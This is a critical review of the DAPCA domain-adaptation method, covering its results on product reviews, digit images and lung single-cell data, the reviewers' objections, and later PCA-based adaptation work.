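Orouji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets*, warn that adaptation can do more harm than good if the domains cannot be reconciled, and that biologists have hardly studied when this is the case. Reverse validation can compare DAPCA's settings, but it cannot show that any of them works better than no adaptation. Any available target labels should therefore also be used to test a classifier trained on the source without adaptation.

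## Results on product reviews, digit images and lung cells

### Sentiment in Amazon reviews

Mirkes and colleagues also tried DAPCA on three kinds of real data. One was a set of Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, which Ganin and colleagues had used to test DANN. Each review is labeled positive or negative. The classifier is trained on reviews of one type of product and tested on reviews of another, where people praise and complain in partly different words.

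Mirkes and colleagues described each review by 1,000 numerical features and reduced them to 200 components with PCA, supervised PCA or DAPCA. They trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on each set of components, and another on all 1,000 features. In most pairings of product types, the DAPCA components gave the best results on the target product type.

It is hard to tell how much better they were because the paper plots the accuracies but doesn't give the figures in the text. It also doesn't report how many pairings DAPCA won. Four product types allow twelve pairings of source and target, so if the researchers ran them all, "most" could mean as few as seven.

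The settings were α = 0, γ = 1 and k = 5, whereas α = 1 and γ = 100 worked on the artificial data. With α = 0, the objective has no term that pulls members of the same source class together. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the source part of the objective is ordinary PCA with extra weight on the direction joining the two class means. Supervised PCA with the same α uses the labels in the same way, so any advantage DAPCA has over it must come from the target data.

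Mirkes and colleagues do not explain how they chose these values. If they used accuracy on the target to choose them, the comparison favours DAPCA, because ordinary PCA has no strengths to adjust. They also left DANN out of this test, although Ganin and colleagues had already run it on the same reviews.

### Digit images

The image test used three collections of digits. MNIST contains scanned handwritten digits, MNIST-M shows the same kind of digits against coloured photographic backgrounds, and SVHN consists of house numbers cut from street photographs. Mirkes and colleagues tested adaptation from MNIST to MNIST-M and from SVHN to MNIST.

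Mirkes and colleagues applied DAPCA to features extracted from the digit images, not to the pixels. The features came from the convolutional network inside DANN, which processes an image through a series of layers. They trained this network by itself on the labelled source images and recorded the features from its last layer for both domains. After applying DAPCA, they kept every component with a non-negative eigenvalue and trained a logistic regression on the result. For comparison, they trained the full DANN, which uses the unlabelled target images throughout training.

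They scored each method by the share of a gap that it closed:

b = (A_DA − A_noDA) / (A_top − A_noDA)

A_noDA is the accuracy on the target without adaptation, A_DA is the accuracy with it, and A_top is the accuracy of a network trained on the target's true labels. Suppose a network classifies 60% of the target digits correctly without adaptation and could reach 90% if trained on their labels. A method that raises the accuracy to 75% closes half the gap, so b = (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 50%. If adaptation lowers the accuracy, b is negative.

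| Source and target | Gap closed by DAPCA | Gap closed by DANN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 8% | 79% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 23% | 57% |

Both methods have the same gap within each row, so DANN gained about ten times as much accuracy as DAPCA on MNIST-M and two and a half times as much on MNIST. Comparing b between rows is less useful because 8% of a wide gap can mean more correct digits than 23% of a narrow one.

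Mirkes and colleagues call DAPCA's performance "relatively modest" and find it unsurprising. Most of DANN's learning takes place in the convolutional layers, which process the target images during training. DAPCA is applied only after a network's convolutional layers have learned features that suit the source. If those layers give a 3 and an 8 on a busy background the same feature values, no projection can separate them.

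This explanation is plausible, but it means the test changed two things at once, because DANN differs from DAPCA both in its method and in how much of the network it can alter. Running CORAL on the same last-layer features would have shown how DAPCA compares with another method under the same restriction, but Mirkes and colleagues did not include that comparison.

Training DANN took tens of hours on a CPU, while adaptation with DAPCA took a few minutes. Those few minutes don't seem to include training the network that supplies the features. People also usually train image networks on graphics processors, which would make DANN considerably faster.

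One argument for a linear method was that adversarial networks need a lot of data, so Mirkes and colleagues repeated the digit test with only 3,000 images for training and testing in each domain. DANN still did better, but by a smaller margin, which gives the argument some support. Orouji and colleagues note that a typical brain-imaging or microbiome study may have only a few dozen to a few hundred samples, with thousands of features. DAPCA might compare better on such data, but the digit test did not use samples that small.

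### Lung cells

The third test used data on gene activity in single cells from normal lung tissue, taken from three patients who were having part of a lung removed because of a tumour. The laboratory that produced the data had sorted the cells into four groups: epithelial cells, which line the airways; endothelial cells, which line blood vessels; immune cells; and stromal cells, which form the supporting tissue. After quality checks, 65,667 cells remained.

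In the raw data, cells of the same type from different patients formed separate clouds. Biologists call such differences between datasets batch effects, and call removing them batch correction. Causes of batch effects include differences between patients, laboratory staff and sequencing technologies.

Mirkes and colleagues scaled every cell to the same total count, took logarithms, and replaced each cell with the average of its five nearest neighbours to reduce noise. They kept the 10,000 most variable genes in each dataset. They used the first patient's dataset, the largest, as the source and the other two together as the target. PCA, supervised PCA and DAPCA each produced 30 components.

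To measure how well the datasets mixed, the researchers trained a classifier to identify a cell's dataset from its 20 nearest neighbours. Lower accuracy means better mixing. They also shuffled the dataset labels to find the accuracy expected by chance. The classifier was less accurate on DAPCA's components than on those of the other two methods. For endothelial cells, its accuracy was close to chance.

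Stromal cells mixed less well, perhaps because "stromal" covers several kinds of cell. Mirkes and colleagues then analysed these cells separately. They ran a standard clustering algorithm on the first patient's stromal cells, found four clusters, and used these as the class labels. With these labels, DAPCA mixed the datasets almost as well as possible. The second analysis used finer labels and also excluded all other cells, so it is unclear which change helped.

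Three of the four clusters at least partly mixed with cells from the other patients. The fourth stayed separate, and Mirkes and colleagues suggest it could be a cell type found only in the first dataset. DAPCA can keep such a cluster separate because source points need no links. They also say that DAPCA can accommodate groups found only in the target, but the rerun does not support this. Such groups are harder to handle because target cells always get links. Mirkes and colleagues mention mutual nearest neighbours as a possible refinement. This would link two cells only if each was among the other's closest matches, which might leave more cells without a counterpart unlinked.

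In the analysis of all the cells, another cluster from the first patient stood apart after PCA but blended in after DAPCA. Mirkes and colleagues count this as good integration. It could also mean that DAPCA hid a real difference between the patients, and the mixing score would improve either way.

The test therefore also needed a measure of how well DAPCA preserved the cell types. Mirkes and colleagues judged this by eye from plots made with UMAP, a non-linear method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can distort distances. All three datasets came with cell-type labels, so the researchers could have trained a classifier on the first patient's labels and counted how many of the other two patients' cells it classified correctly, but they report no such figure. By a distinction that Orouji and colleagues draw, the lung test is about batch correction, which mainly aims to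 remove technical variation, rather than domain adaptation, which aims to produce models that work across domains.

Specialists in single-cell data measure both mixing and the preservation of cell types. *Systematic benchmarking and optimal strategy selection of cross-species integration methods* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods for combining brain-cell data from up to seven mammal species, using seven measures of mixing and four of cell-type preservation. As the number of species grew, one popular method, Seurat v5 with canonical correlation analysis, still mixed them well but increasingly blurred the cell types together, which a mixing score alone would not have shown.

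DAPCA was not among the 13 methods. scANVI, a neural network that learns from cell-type labels as DAPCA does, performed best overall. Some PCA-based methods also did well. One that runs PCA on each dataset and then looks for matching cells was among the four that Wang and colleagues found most stable across evolutionary distances. Combining data from different species is harder than combining data from different patients, so these rankings may not apply to the lung data, but Mirkes and colleagues did not test DAPCA against any standard batch-correction tool.

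### The reviewers' objections and the stated limitations

*Entropy* published the reviewers' reports alongside the paper. One reviewer asked for a comparison with CORAL and for results on VisDA, a standard image benchmark for domain adaptation, arguing that a method whose main advantage is speed should run on it easily. Mirkes and colleagues added CORAL only to the test on artificial data. On VisDA, they replied that none of them necessarily had enough expertise to prepare image data.

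They also argued that the linear methods solve different tasks, because most of them ignore the source labels. This is not a strong reason to leave them out, because one can still train a classifier on the features they produce and measure its accuracy on the target. Mirkes and colleagues compared the same methods this way on the artificial data. No test on real data compares DAPCA with CORAL, subspace alignment or transfer component analysis.

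The other two reviewers were satisfied after revisions. The one who had asked for more tests ended up opposing publication because it would "encourage people to use this method", which seemed to the reviewer a bad idea. The reviewer's report gives no further reason. Mirkes and colleagues answered that the method is useful in certain situations, and added a discussion of its limitations. Their preprint dated 19 December 2022 reports the same tests without that discussion.

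The journal version describes three limitations of DAPCA. Tuning it takes effort, which can make a simpler linear method more convenient. Neural networks may be preferable for data such as images, which need a non-linear encoding. DAPCA is also harder to build into a deep network than some other linear methods.

Mirkes and colleagues still expect DAPCA to do better than other methods when much of the variation in both domains is unrelated to the classes, which they consider typical of biological data. However, this advantage is clear only on the artificial data, which they designed to have such variation. In the lung data, the four groups of cells differ strongly in gene activity, so the classes account for much of the variation.

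### Use of DAPCA and later work

In their reply to the reviewers, Mirkes and colleagues mention that a package for combining single-cell datasets already includes DAPCA. *Transmorph* (Fouché, Chadoutaud and colleagues, 2023) appears to describe this package. Two of the paper's four authors, Aziz Fouché and Andrei Zinovyev, also worked on DAPCA, so this is not an independent use. Nobody outside the original group seems to have published a test of DAPCA.

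Zuo and Khashabi's *More Than Efficiency* (2026) is the closest parallel to the digit test in later work on adapting PCA to shifted data, because it also leaves a trained network unchanged and projects its output. The networks are search models, which turn queries and documents into vectors and return the documents closest to a query. They often do poorly in specialised fields such as medicine or finance. Zuo and Khashabi ran ordinary PCA on queries from the new field, kept 90% of the components, and projected both queries and documents onto them. The method needs no labels or source data.

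Zuo and Khashabi tried nine models on 14 datasets. Fitting PCA to the queries alone improved the ranking of the top ten results in 95 of the 126 combinations (75.4%), while fitting it to the queries and documents together improved the ranking in 71 (56.3%). Some scores fell sharply. On a dataset of programming problems, one model lost 16% of its score with PCA fitted to the queries and 53% with PCA fitted to both. A very simple projection can therefore help with a shift, but the result depends heavily on which data it is fitted to. Zuo and Khashabi suggest that variation among documents often reflects topic and style rather than what users are looking for. DAPCA was designed for a similar problem, but it needs class labels, which this kind of search does not provide.

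*TL-PCA* (Hendy and Dar, 2024) addresses cases with few target samples, where ordinary PCA gives unreliable directions. It adds a term to the objective that uses the principal directions of a related source dataset. DAPCA, by contrast, assumes that unlabelled target data are plentiful and that the source labels are what matters.

*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026) builds a form of PCA into deep networks. It starts from a classical method that finds one set of axes for several datasets while allowing the variances along them to differ. The usual algorithm for this swaps axes in discrete steps, so a network cannot learn through it by gradient descent. Chen and Seghouane replaced it with a series of smooth steps that can serve as network layers, and report competitive accuracy on four image benchmarks. Their networks have to work on domains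 for which they have no data, not even unlabelled data. DAPCA's choice of nearest neighbours is also a discrete step, so a trainable version would need a similar change.

DANN is still a standard point of comparison, though newer methods outperform it. Napoli (2026), in *Variance-reduced Domain Adaptation using Paired Sampling*, tested it on images of four dog breeds, with different backgrounds in the source and target data. Average accuracy was 58.6% without adaptation, 62.5% with a version of CORAL that acts as a penalty during network training, and 67.5% with DANN. However, DANN was less accurate than the unadapted network in two of the six versions of the task, although one of these differences was within the margin of error.

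Napoli attributes much of CORAL's weakness to noise, because networks train on small batches and covariances estimated from a small batch are inaccurate. Choosing source and target examples that balance one another raised CORAL's average to 70.2%, above DANN's. DAPCA avoids this problem because it uses all the data at once. A version trained in batches would probably have it too, and the nearest source point within a batch might be a poor match.

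Adversarial networks are also used in single-cell biology, the field where Mirkes and colleagues see the strongest case for using DAPCA. *Out of distribution learning in bioinformatics*, a review by Shi, Xu and Hu (2025), describes several that remove batch effects or transfer cell labels. One of them, scAdapt, transfers labels from one dataset to another despite batch effects, and classified cells more accurately than earlier methods. DAPCA would have faced the same task if the lung test had included predicting the cell types of the second and third patients.
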